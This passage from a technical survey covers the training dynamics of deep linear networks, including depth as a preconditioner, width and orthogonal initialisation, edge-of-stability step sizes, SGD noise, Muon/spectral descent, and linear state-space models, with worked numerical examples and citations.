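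Arora and colleagues also prove that for more than two layers, no penalty on w added to the loss could produce the same updates. An update with such a penalty is still the gradient of some function, so its integral around any closed path is zero. They construct a closed path on which the integral of the update above is not zero.

### Rates far from the target and close to it

The two parts of the preconditioner help explain a theorem of Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*. The theorem applies when the inputs are whitened, the start is balanced and some layer has a single unit, as in every network with one output. The initial end-to-end map must also be correlated with the strongest mode of the target and not be close to zero. If s is the strength of that mode and the other modes are weak enough, the guaranteed rate is proportional to Ls^(2−2/L) while the network is far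 from the target, and to s^(2−2/L) once it is close.

"Far" means the learned strength is more than √6 (about 2.4) times the target strength, so the theorem's benefit of depth applies to networks that start with too large a map. At that stage most of the error is in the length of w, which the preconditioner corrects L times as fast as its direction. Closer to the target, errors in direction can dominate, and the preconditioner does not speed up their correction by the factor L.

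In Eftekhari's simulation with five inputs, the initial vector was ten times as long as the target and pointed about 30 degrees away from it. Deeper networks approached the target faster at first but seemed slower close to it. His theorem gives only a guarantee, so he leaves the exact rate near the target open. For one output and whitened inputs, the preconditioner formula shows that errors in direction shrink near the target at the rate s^(2−2/L)/τ, where s is the target's length and L is the number of layers. For s = 0.25, this rate falls from 0.25/τ with two layers to 0.09/τ with eight. For targets longer than 1, it rises with depth.

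### Which losses benefit from depth

The preconditioner does not by itself reduce the number of training steps, because larger updates can make training unstable. Arora and colleagues use an example with two training points to explain why the outcome depends on the loss. The first has input (1, 0) and target y₁, and the second has input (0, 1) and target y₂. The loss for each is the p-th power of its error, divided by p. In a one-layer network, each step multiplies an error Δ by 1 − ηΔ^(p−2).

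If y₁ = 10, y₂ = 1, p = 4 and both weights start near zero, the first error starts at 10, so η must stay below 2/10² = 0.02. The second error starts at 1. At η = 0.02, it takes about 75 steps to halve and another 300 to halve again, because the limit set by the larger target is far too small for the second weight.

In a deeper network, |w| approaches 10 as the first weight grows, which multiplies the updates of the second weight by up to 10 with two layers and 22 with three. The first weight stays stable because its factor Δ² shrinks with its error. Part of the gain is needed to keep the first weight stable while it is still growing. With the squared loss, p is 2, so the factor Δ^(p−2) is always 1 and cannot offset the larger multiplier. The learning rate therefore has to be smaller.

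Their experiments are consistent with this account. They trained networks on 2,565 examples to predict ethanol concentration from 128 sensor features. When every network used a learning rate of 0.001, deeper networks converged faster even with the squared loss. When they tuned the learning rate for each network, two and three layers were slightly slower than one with the squared loss, but much faster with the fourth-power loss. The first result mostly reflects a learning rate that was too low for the shallow networks.

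Hidden layers with 1 unit and with 100 units gave similar curves. This fits the preconditioner formula, which does not include the width. However, the formula assumes balanced weights and does not cover the random initializations for which width matters.

Depth stopped helping when the initial weights were too small. With the fourth-power loss and weights near zero, a four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer network had still made none after 100,000. With each matrix initialized at or near the identity, both networks started learning immediately and learned faster than the one-layer network. Identity matrices are balanced, so the preconditioner formula still applies, and their product does not shrink as layers are added.

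### Hard tasks under the squared loss

Depth can also help with the squared loss, at least under gradient flow. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, October 2026) studies networks with one output whose input variances and target weights follow power laws. Bordelon and Pehlevan had found that a second layer improves the rate at which the loss falls on hard tasks, but that further layers add nothing. Watanabe and colleagues find that every further layer improves it. They attribute the difference to the earlier argument, which applied the two-layer relation between weight growth and learning speed at all depths, though they note that the two settings are not directly comparable.

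Their argument follows from the preconditioner. Define a rescaled time q that advances at the rate |w|^(2−2/L)/τ. Measured in q, the loss falls as q^(−r) at every depth, where r is the exponent of a one-layer or lazy network. On hard tasks, where r is below 1, |w|² keeps growing as q^(1−r). The rescaled clock therefore speeds up during training, and q grows as t^(L/(1+r(L−1))). In ordinary time the loss falls as

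t^(−rL/(1+r(L−1))).

For r = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.67 with two layers to 0.75 with three and 0.89 with eight. Reducing the loss tenfold therefore takes 32 times as much training time with two layers, 22 times with three and 13 times with eight. If r is above 1, the exponent is r at every depth. At r = 1, depth changes only a logarithmic factor.

These exponents describe the phase after the plateau. If each layer starts at a small scale a, the network leaves the plateau after a time of order ln(1/a) with two layers and a^(−(L−2)) with L ≥ 3 layers, as in the mode equation. For hard tasks, Watanabe and colleagues prove the same exponents for initial weights of ordinary size, in the limit of many inputs. In simulations with up to 8,192 inputs, the measured exponents moved towards the predictions as the number of inputs grew, though deeper networks converged more slowly.

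The same pattern appeared in a regression task built from colour images, for which r was about 0.48. Deeper linear networks had steeper loss curves, and the curves nearly coincided when plotted against rescaled time. In ReLU networks, depth lowered the loss late in training on a task with r = 0.6 but gave no consistent advantage at r = 1.4.

The theorem is consistent with the slight slowdown that Arora and colleagues measured with tuned learning rates. The curvature of the loss grows at least in proportion to |w|^(2−2/L), the same factor that speeds up the rescaled clock q. If the largest stable learning rate shrinks by that factor, the number of steps at that rate is proportional to q. The loss would then fall with the same exponent in steps at every depth, even though depth improves the exponent in flow time.

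### Why narrow deep networks get stuck

Practitioners usually start from random weights, and a product of many random weights tends to be very small. If each of 20 weights is Gaussian with variance 1, their product typically has a size of about three millionths, although rare large products bring its mean square to exactly 1. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other 19, so it is usually tiny as well.

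Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, turns this into a theorem about networks with one unit per layer. If the initial weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, gradient descent almost always needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with L. This holds even if the learning rate also grows exponentially with L, up to a certain rate. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient is tiny throughout a region around the initial weights, not only at the weights themselves.

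Starting near the identity does not always help. Shamir also considers weights that all start close to 1 when the target is negative, for example −1. The weights shrink together, and when each has fallen to about 0.75, their product is about 0.75^L. Training then nearly stops until one weight crosses zero and changes the sign of the product. This phase also takes time exponential in L. Shamir proves that, under similar conditions, exponentially many steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

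He then tested square matrices of size 25 with a target of minus the identity, at depths from 2 to 8, running 50 trials for each depth and initialisation. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth for standard Gaussian weights and for matrices very close to the identity, but not when the random deviations from the identity were larger. Exponential slowdown was also uncommon in some experiments with other targets. A single number has to pass through zero to change sign, but a matrix can usually change into another along a path that avoids the flat region.

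### How much width is enough

Wider layers reduce the shrinkage by averaging over more random weights. When a vector passes through L Gaussian layers of width h, scaled to preserve its squared length on average, its typical squared length is multiplied by about e^(−L/h). For L = 20, about 13 per cent remains at width 10 and 82 per cent at width 100. The width must therefore grow in proportion to the depth to keep the typical length from vanishing.

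Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that width growing in this way is enough for fast training. If every hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability gradient descent from Gaussian weights comes within ε of the minimum loss in about κ ln(1/ε) steps, where κ is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero input variance. A one-layer network needs the same order of steps. The result requires neither whitened inputs nor a special target.

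The sufficient width is proportional to Lρκ³m, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the target map, where ρ is the rank of the input data and m is the number of outputs. With L = 10 weight matrices, ρ = 10, κ = 10 and m = 1, this product is 100,000, before multiplying by a large constant. Du and Hu leave open whether the requirement is tight.

Their proof also shows why the number of steps does not depend on L. The rate at which the outputs change is a sum of L terms, one for each layer, and with enough width each term stays close to a multiple of the input covariance. The network then behaves like a one-layer network whose input variances are all L times as large. This makes learning L times faster at a given learning rate, but the learning rate also has to be L times smaller, so the number of steps stays the same.

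Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, show that networks initialized with Gaussian weights need width that grows almost linearly with depth L to train efficiently. If all layers, including the input and output, have width at most of order L^(1−γ) for some positive γ, then with probability at least 0.9 the network's output stays close to zero and the loss hardly changes for a number of steps exponential in L^γ.

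Orthogonal weights remove this requirement. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a product of any number of them does too. Hu and colleagues prove that with suitably scaled orthogonal weights, the sufficient width does not depend on L. It is still proportional to κ² and to the number of outputs, among other factors, and must be at least the number of inputs. With the best learning rate the theorem allows, each step again reduces the excess loss by a fraction of order 1/κ.

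Saxe and colleagues had observed this difference on MNIST in 2013, using the same architecture as in their depth experiment. The number of iterations grew with depth when random weights were scaled to preserve the average length of signals, but not when the weights were random orthogonal matrices. The curve for orthogonal matrices coincided with that of networks pretrained layer by layer. At around six layers, the difference in training time was modest. To explain the difference, they computed the singular values of products of Gaussian matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. As the number of matrices increased, most singular values approached zero while a few became very large, so the product preserved length on average but lost most input directions.

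Hu and colleagues measured how wide linear networks must be to train at different depths, using 10 to 1,000 units per layer, depths from 1 to 700, and random data with 1,024 inputs. After 10,000 steps, the smallest width at which Gaussian networks trained successfully rose in proportion to depth. For orthogonal weights, it was roughly the same at all depths. All the widths tested were below the number of inputs, so the orthogonal networks trained well even where the theorem does not apply.

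Orthogonal initialization does not help in a network with one unit per layer. The only orthogonal 1 × 1 matrices are 1 and −1, and Shamir notes that gradient descent with small steps can fail to converge from these initial weights if their product has the wrong sign. The theorem of Hu and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the network to be wide enough.

The conditions of both positive theorems put the network in the lazy regime. In the proof for orthogonal weights, the products of successive layers stay within about 10 per cent of their initial scale throughout training. The theorems show that sufficient width can prevent depth from slowing training, but they don't describe the rich regime.

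## From continuous time to training steps and other optimisers

The preceding sections give rates per unit of flow time, but the amount of computation depends on the number of training steps. Reaching flow time t takes t/(ητ) steps of size η, where τ now stands for a fixed unit of time. A network with a faster flow therefore needs fewer steps only if it can still be trained with about the same step size.

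### Curvature limits the step

Consider a mode close to its target weight, with remaining error δ = w* − u and total squared weight T = |a|² + |b|². One step of gradient descent adds ηλδb to a and ηλδa to b. The learned strength u = a·b then rises by about ηλTδ, and the error becomes

(1 − ηλT)δ.

The product λT is both the curvature of the loss along the mode and the rate at which gradient flow removes the error. The error shrinks only if ηλT is below 2, and changes sign at every step if ηλT is above 1. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the same rule for deep networks in general, with the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in place of λT.

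All modes share one learning rate, so the largest curvature limits the learning rate for the whole network. A change that makes every mode learn ten times faster in continuous time also makes the largest usable learning rate ten times smaller, so training at that learning rate takes the same number of steps.

If two modes have rates R₁ > R₂, the best step size near the solution is 2/(R₁ + R₂). Each step then multiplies the size of both errors by (R₁ − R₂)/(R₁ + R₂), which depends only on the ratio of the rates. The table applies this to modes with s = 4 and s = 1 and whitened inputs. K is the conserved quantity from the section on width and is the same for both modes here. The last column gives the number of steps until both errors have shrunk a hundredfold.

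| Network | Rates | Best step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two layers, balanced | 8 and 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Two layers, balanced, targets ten times as strong | 80 and 20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Two layers, √K = 10 | 12.8 and 10.2 | 0.087 | 3 |
| Two layers, √K = 100 | 100.3 and 100.0 | 0.010 | 1 |

Strengthening the targets makes the flow ten times faster but saves no steps. Raising √K from 0 to 10 makes the strong mode only 1.6 times faster, but it saves seven of the ten steps because it brings the two rates closer. The one-layer network is still best, because whitened inputs already give all its modes the same rate.

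If the input variances differ, large initial weights bring the ratio of the rates only as far as the ratio of the variances, which a one-layer network already has. Balanced weights can give two modes the same final rate, but the network must also remove crosstalk between the modes, and the ratio of the two crosstalk rates is still the ratio of the variances. For example, two modes with variances of 4 and 1 and target weights of 0.25 and 1 both have s = 1, so they both finish at a rate of 2. The error that links input direction j to output direction i decays at the rate λⱼ(wᵢ* + wⱼ*), so the two crosstalk rates are 5 and 1.25, a ratio of 4.

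### Savings that remain

Even after this correction, a shorter plateau reduces the number of training steps. For initial weights of variance 0.0001 and a mode with s = 1, widening the hidden layer from 1,000 to 100,000 units shortens the half-time by a factor of 41 in flow time. If each network uses the same fraction of its largest stable step size, the wider one needs a quarter as many steps for the mode to reach half strength.

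Widening a layer at a fixed total weight also helps, because it makes the starting weights better conditioned. The slow directions then need fewer steps, and the fast ones allow a larger step size.

The limit on the step size can also change during training. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* points out that a single curvature bound covers all weights of a one-layer network, but a two-layer network has only local bounds. Its curvature grows with its weights, so a step size that was safe at the start may be too large by the end.

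### Steps beyond the limit

In nonlinear networks, gradient descent on the full dataset often raises the largest curvature until it reaches about 2/η. After that, the loss still falls overall, but not at every step. This regime is called the edge of stability.

For a balanced two-layer mode with whitened inputs, each step multiplies both weights by 1 + η(s − u), and this formula determines the behaviour beyond the stability limit. The curvature at the solution is 2s, so the limit is ηs = 1. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) works out what repeated steps do on either side of this limit when the initial weights are not too large.

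| ηs | Behaviour of the mode |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | Converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.83 to 1 | Converges, but the loss can rise on some steps |
| 1 to 1.24 | Alternates between two values |
| 1.24 to 1.30 | Repeats every 4, 8, 16 or more steps |
| 1.30 to 2 | Stays bounded but is mostly chaotic |
| Above 2 | Generally diverges |

At ηs = 1.1, for example, u alternates between 66 and 125 per cent of its target. The oscillation's amplitude grows gradually from zero as η passes the limit. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) also finds this gradual onset in two-layer linear networks, with an analysis that does not depend on their width.

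Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, determine which modes oscillate in networks with L weight matrices. They assume the layers' singular vectors are already aligned with the target. At the balanced solution, mode i has curvature Lsᵢ^(2−2/L), which equals 2sᵢ for two layers. They prove that this solution is the flattest minimum. If η exceeds 2 divided by the strongest mode's curvature at this solution, no minimum is flat enough for gradient descent to settle in. At smaller η, the network may still oscillate for a while around a less balanced minimum.

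As η increases, the modes cross their limits in order of strength, strongest first. In the range that the theorem covers, every mode beyond its limit alternates between a value below its target and a value between one and two times its target, while the others stay at their targets. An experiment tested this with three 50 × 50 weight matrices and a target with strengths 10, 9.5 and 9, for which the limits are about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. In each interval between limits, the predicted number of modes kept oscillating. When η was between the first two limits, the second mode also oscillated for a time before settling.

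The strengths in this test were close together, which matters for the result. In a balanced two-layer network, the second mode starts to oscillate at ηs₂ = 1 and the strongest generally diverges above ηs₁ = 2, so both can oscillate without diverging only if s₂ is more than half of s₁. The theorem's range also extends up to 2.8 times a mode's limit if the next mode is weak enough, but in Hofmann's calculation for two layers, two-value oscillations are stable only up to 1.24 times the limit.

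Exceeding the limit can still save time, because the weaker modes keep converging while the strongest one oscillates, and they learn faster with a larger step. Hofmann shows that the best learning rate for a wide linear network can therefore lie above the first limit. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting with a large learning rate and lowering it later, so that the network settles in a flat region.

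Large steps also break the conservation of imbalance. For two scalar weights and whitened inputs, expanding the squares shows that one step changes the imbalance to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²(s − u)²).

The correction to the imbalance is proportional to η², so it vanishes under gradient flow. With s = 1 and a nearly balanced start at u = 0.001, training removes about 3 per cent of the imbalance at η = 0.01 and about half of it at η = 0.2. The imbalance stops changing once the mode converges, because s − u is then zero, but it continues to shrink if a sustained oscillation keeps s − u away from zero. In a two-weight example with s = 5, Ghosh and colleagues found that gradient flow conserved the imbalance, step sizes just below the limit reduced it for a while, and step sizes above the limit drove it to zero.

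A deep linear network does not reach the edge of stability if the curvature of its strongest mode at the balanced solution is below 2/η, because training ends before the curvature reaches that limit. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why curvature rises only mildly when nonlinear networks learn simple tasks.

### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random sample of examples, so the gradient is noisy and correct only on average. Corlouer and colleagues found that this noise slows learning but that the network still learns stronger modes first.

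In the standard experiments, the target has three modes with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks have two or four 12 × 12 weight matrices with small random initial weights of variance 12⁻³. The inputs are whitened and Gaussian, and each training step uses one new example and a learning rate of η = 0.005.

They describe training by a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random noise to gradient flow. For balanced and aligned weights without noise in the targets, the variance of u grows at the rate

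(2ηL²/b)(s − u)² u^(4−4/L),

where b is the batch size and time is in units of τ. This noise is almost absent on the plateau, where u is small, and vanishes again when the mode reaches its target. It peaks when u is at half its target with two layers and at 60 per cent with four. In the experiments, the noise peaked before the network had fully learned each mode, and its maximum was proportional to η and to 1/b, as predicted.

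The paper measures the delay relative to this continuous model. Stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, whereas a simulation of the differential equation took about 30. The paper also plots the delay relative to ordinary gradient descent but gives no number for it.

Noise along the mode itself cannot explain a sevenfold gap in a two-layer network. On the plateau, an example whose input has component x along the mode multiplies both weights by 1 + ηsx². Averaging the logarithm of this factor over Gaussian x shows that noise slows the typical growth by a fraction of about ηs, which is 0.5 per cent for the strongest mode. This calculation ignores the crosstalk that single examples also create. The experiments give good evidence that the order of learning stays the same with small batches, but the sevenfold gap does not measure how much noise slows training.

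If the targets are noisy, the modes never settle completely. With two layers, s = 1, η = 0.005, one example per step and target noise of variance 0.1, the paper's formula gives fluctuations in u with a standard deviation of about 2 per cent of the target.

### An optimiser that finishes weak modes first

Gradient descent learns strong modes first because they have larger gradients. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, removes most of this difference in size. It combines the gradient of each weight matrix with earlier gradients through momentum, then sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to approximately 1. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version of Muon that uses no momentum and sets the nonzero singular values of the gradient to exactly 1.

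Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare its continuous limit with gradient flow in a two-layer linear network, building on earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. For whitened inputs and decoupled modes, the gradient for the incoming weight a is proportional to b(s − ab). Setting the singular values to 1 keeps only its sign. With τ = 1, both weights then follow

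da/dt = 1 and db/dt = 1

until ab reaches s. Starting from zero, a and b both equal t, so u = t² and the mode finishes at t = √s.

Every unfinished mode has the same strength at any given time, so weaker modes reach their targets sooner. For modes with s = 4 and s = 1, the weak mode finishes at t = 1, when the strong mode has reached a quarter of its target. The strong mode finishes at t = 2. Under gradient flow from small weights, the strong mode is nearly complete before the weak one leaves its plateau. The data are the same for both optimisers, so the strong-first order depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

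Spectral descent also has no plateau, because the weights grow at full speed from the start. The argument extends to L balanced layers, where u = t^L and a mode finishes at time s^(1/L). It also extends to unequal input variances, as long as the modes stay separate. A two-layer mode then finishes at time √w*, which depends on λ and s only through their ratio.

Dragutinović and colleagues find the same pattern in linear attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in transformers. In their model, the strength of each direction is a product of three weights and grows as t³. For long input sequences, all directions grow at the same speed, but each has a final value of 1/λ, so high-variance directions finish first.

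Spectral descent saves the most time when the strengths differ widely. For two modes with s = 1 and s = 0.01 that both start at u₀ = 0.0001, gradient descent at half its largest stable step needs about 460 steps to bring the weaker mode to half strength. Spectral descent with η = 0.01 fully learns the weaker mode in about 10 steps and the stronger one in about 100.

The drawback is that spectral steps do not shrink near the solution. Even a tiny error produces a full step, so u keeps oscillating around its target by about 2η√s. For the weak mode in this example, that is 20 per cent of the target. Dragutinović and colleagues observed such oscillations in their simulations, and adding momentum did not remove them. Accurate convergence therefore requires lowering the learning rate.

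The assumption of decoupled modes may also matter more for spectral descent than for gradient flow, under which small random weights align with the modes on their own. Dragutinović and colleagues note that spectral descent does not produce this alignment in linear attention, because all directions grow equally. In their simulations from random weights, the network still learned all directions at once.

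### What the order of learning is worth

Learning weak modes early can be an advantage. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a model that stores items that occur with different frequencies. Gradient descent learns rare items more slowly, and its total loss falls only as 1/t. Muon learns rare and common items at nearly the same rate, and its loss falls exponentially. Normalising the gradient sped up gradient descent, but it still learned more slowly and less evenly than Muon, so normalising the overall step size does not explain all of Muon's advantage.

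Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the drawbacks. Their clearest test uses a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind of input represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the task is always the same mapping from numbers to outputs. Each kind of input and output has its own weight matrix, and all of them share a 64 × 64 matrix in the middle. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of inputs and outputs.

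Both optimisers fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent also gave correct outputs for the unseen pairings, but the one trained by spectral descent did not. Under gradient descent, a solution that many pairings share receives gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than separate solutions for each pairing. Spectral descent removes this advantage by giving every direction the same speed. Under gradient descent, the shared matrix ended up with a rank of about 4, the rank of the task. Its effective rank was considerably higher under spectral descent.

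In a second experiment, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits and added to each image a bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the digit and the pixel disagreed at test time, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Gradient descent learned the strongest feature first, which helped it recognise digits only when the digit was that feature. When they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon recognised digits better because it learned both features together.

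The evidence from transformers is weaker. A small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the trained step of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on the unseen step. The advantage of stochastic gradient descent disappeared with the cross-entropy loss, with layer normalisation or extra nonlinear layers, and with attention heads of lower rank. Adam, another widely used optimiser, also failed on the unseen step. All of these experiments were small enough to run in minutes on one graphics processor.

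Small batches can bring back the strong-first order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, add noise to the gradient before spectral descent normalises it. The noise sometimes reverses the direction of a mode's step. If the remaining error s − u is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, about 54 per cent of steps go the right way, compared with 58 per cent if the error is twice as large. The average speed, which is proportional to the excess over 50 per cent, therefore doubles with the error. In a suitably rescaled time, a two-layer mode follows

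du/dt = √u (s − u).

Starting from zero, a mode reaches half strength at time 1.76/√s, so a mode with s = 4 takes half as long as one with s = 1. Without noise, the mode with s = 4 takes twice as long as the one with s = 1. With noise, the separation between modes is still milder than under gradient flow, where the time is roughly proportional to 1/s, but it increases with depth. In simulations with real batches, Jacobs and Burkholz saw longer delays between modes than this equation predicts. They suggest that this is because their simplified noise is equally strong in all directions.

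They also trained vision and language models with Muon and found that smaller batches gave representations of lower effective rank, which fits a preference for strong features. But a small batch does not guarantee this preference. Spectral descent failed on the unseen pairings in the test with seven kinds of input and output, even though each batch contained only 14 examples.

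## Linear state-space models with fixed internal dynamics

When the state matrix A of a linear state-space model is fixed, training changes only the input matrix B and the output matrix C. Smékal, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models*, show that with a single state, B and C follow the equations of a two-layer linear network. They also conclude that a larger state shortens training, but this holds only under a restrictive assumption.

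### From a recurrence to a filter

The model is

x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t, y_t = C x_t.

Here u_t, with a time subscript, is the input at step t, while u alone remains the learned strength. With one state, A, B and C are single numbers a, b and c, and unrolling the recurrence gives

y_t = cb (u_t + a u_(t−1) + a² u_(t−2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the filtered input f_t, which gives older inputs less weight. At a = 0.9, an input from ten steps ago has weight 0.35.

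Smékal and colleagues reach the same point through the Fourier transform, which writes a sequence as a sum of oscillations. Delaying a sequence by one step multiplies its component at frequency ω by e^(−iω). The recurrence therefore becomes x̂ = a e^(−iω) x̂ + b û, an ordinary equation at each frequency, and solving it gives

ŷ(ω) = cb û(ω) / (1 − a e^(−iω)).

The factor 1/(1 − a e^(−iω)) is the frequency response of the state. At a = 0.9, its magnitude is 10 for a constant input and 0.53 for an input that changes sign at every step. The loss is the same, up to a constant, whether the squared error is summed over time or over frequencies.

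The step assumes that A is diagonal, so each state acts as a separate filter and the output is the sum of the states' responses, each multiplied by its own cᵢbᵢ. The step also assumes that A is stable, with every |aᵢ| below 1, because otherwise the sum over past inputs can grow without limit.

Smékal and colleagues also make an approximation by using infinite sums, as if the sequence had no beginning, whereas a real sequence usually starts from a zero state. The error is small if the sequence is much longer than the memory. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and a sequence of 100 steps, the approximation gives an average f_t² of 5.3 instead of the exact 5.0 at a = 0.9, but 50 instead of 29 at a = 0.99.

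Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) criticize the diagonal assumption in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, objecting that earlier theories of learning in these models restricted or ignored the eigenvectors of A. They show that the eigenvalues alone determine which past inputs can be recovered from a linear state, so making A diagonal does not reduce this memory. Changing to the eigenvector basis also leaves the output unchanged, but it changes the gradient flow of B and C unless the eigenvectors are perpendicular, so two models with the same memory can learn at different speeds.

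### Training one state

Let s be the average product of the target and the filtered input, and λ the average of f_t². These are the filtered covariance and the filtered power. (The paper writes σ and η for them, but η is the learning rate here.) The learned strength is u = cb, its target is w* = s/λ, and gradient flow gives

τ db/dt = c(s − λcb)

τ dc/dt = b(s − λcb).

These are the two-layer equations for one mode, with the filtered input in place of the raw input. When the weights start small and balanced, u follows the same sigmoid, with a final time constant of τ/2s. The difference b² − c² stays fixed, and a large difference again removes the plateau.

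If only c is trained, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = b²(s − λu).

When b = 1, this is the one-layer case, with time constant τ/λ. The paper's appendix treats this case at a single frequency, where its η is the raw input power. The rate there must also be multiplied by the squared magnitude of the frequency response.

Each state has a single learning curve rather than a separate mode for each input frequency, because a single product cb multiplies the state's whole frequency response, whose shape is fixed by a. Training can raise or lower this response as a whole, but it can't fit slow oscillations before fast ones.

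The small balanced start is also unusual in practice. Liu and Li (2024), in *Autocorrelation Matters*, study the initialisation of S4D, a widely used state-space model with a diagonal A. They fix every entry of B at 1, which makes this the one-layer case, and draw the initial entries of C at random with variance 1. If B were trained from the same start, the rate for one state could not fall below λ|1 − c²|/τ, where c is the initial readout weight, so a long plateau could occur only if c started close to 1 or −1.

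### What the filter does to power and covariance

For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, often called white inputs, the filtered power is

λ = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²).

The state's activity is about 5.3 at a = 0.9 and 50 at a = 0.99, because a state with a longer memory adds up more past inputs.

The filtered covariance rises only if the target also depends on past inputs. The table compares a target equal to the current input, which requires no memory, with one equal to the filtered input. The one-layer column gives the time constant with b = 1, and the two-layer column gives the half-time from a balanced start at u₀ = 0.001.

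| a | Target | λ | s | w* | C alone | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Current input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.9 | Current input | 5.3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19τ | 2.62τ |
| 0.99 | Current input | 50 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020τ | 1.47τ |
| 0.9 | Filtered input | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1 | 0.19τ | 0.66τ |
| 0.99 | Filtered input | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.020τ | 0.069τ |

A longer memory speeds up training of C alone, whatever the target. When B and C are both trained, a longer memory makes learning much faster only for the target that uses the memory. For the other target, the final time constant stays at τ/2, and the half-time falls only because the mode has less far to grow. The distinction between input variance and input-output covariance in feedforward networks therefore also applies here, with both measured after the filter.

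A poorly chosen A can slow learning, for example when the target is a delayed copy of the input. For a delay of k steps and white inputs, s = a^k. When k = 50, s is 0.005 at a = 0.9 and 0.61 at a = 0.99, so the final time constants in the two-layer case are 97τ and 0.83τ.

The best fit from either state explains only a fraction s²/λ of this target's variance, under 1 per cent even at a = 0.99. For one state, this fraction is the memory function that Guan and colleagues use to measure how well a state retains an input from k steps ago. Its sum over all delays cannot exceed the state size N. They show that the gradient for the readout contains almost no information about the target where the memory function is near zero. They conclude that A should start with the longest possible memory, even if this reduces precision.

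Real inputs are rarely white. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, give the filtered power for any input whose statistics do not change over time:

λ = (R₀ + 2 Σ a^k R_k) / (1 − a²), with k running from 1 upwards,

where R_k is the average product of inputs k steps apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring inputs and shrinks by the same factor with every further step. At a = 0.9 the power is then 50 instead of 5.3, and at a = 0.99 it is about 870 instead of 50. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of −0.9, so that they tend to alternate in sign, the power at a = 0.9 is only 0.55.

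Image sequences resemble the first case. Liu and Li treated MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images as sequences of pixels and measured the largest eigenvalue of their autocorrelation matrix. This eigenvalue grew almost in proportion to the sequence length, whereas for white inputs it would stay at 1. The white-noise formula can therefore greatly underestimate the power of a slow state on such data.

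Designers can offset the extra power by scaling the input. Zucchet and Orvieto consider a factor of √(1 − a²), which gives every state a power of 1 on white inputs. With the positively correlated inputs above, the powers after scaling are still 9.5 and 17.

S4D scales its inputs differently because it converts a differential equation to discrete steps of length Δ, which also multiplies the input by approximately Δ. For a continuous decay rate of ½, Δ = 0.1 gives a = 0.951 and Δ = 0.01 gives a = 0.995. The input factor reduces the powers of these two states on white inputs from 10.5 and 100 to 0.1 and 0.01, so the state with the longer memory learns ten times more slowly instead of ten times faster. On a constant input, both states have a power of 4 with this factor included.

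With a single state, filtering does not change the number of training steps near the solution. It affects that number mainly when several states with different powers share one learning rate.

### Does a larger state learn faster?

Smékal and colleagues extend their solution to N states and conclude that over-parameterisation speeds up convergence. They give convergence times of order τ/(Ns) for training both B and C, and τ/(N²λ) for training C alone. Rederiving these results shows which assumption produces the powers of N.

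Suppose all N states have the same decay a, every entry of B equals b and every entry of C equals c. The states then carry identical signals, and the learned strength is u = Nbc. If b and c are each one trainable number that all the entries share, a small change in c changes u by N times b. Gradient flow gives

τ dc/dt = Nb(s − λu)

τ db/dt = Nc(s − λu).

For b = c, this becomes

τ du/dt = 2Nu(s − λu),

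which is N times as fast as the one-state equation. If b stays at 1 and only c is trained, the result is τ du/dt = N²(s − λu). One factor of N comes from the larger gradient, and the other from the effect of c on all N outputs at once. Both published scalings follow.

In an ordinary state-space model, each entry is a separate parameter. The gradient for cᵢ contains bᵢ alone, not the sum over all states:

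τ dcᵢ/dt = bᵢ(s − λu)

τ dbᵢ/dt = cᵢ(s − λu).

The appendix of *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models* contains componentwise gradients of this kind. From a start with all entries equal, they stay equal throughout training, so the symmetry is the same as before. But now u = Σ bᵢcᵢ follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − λu),

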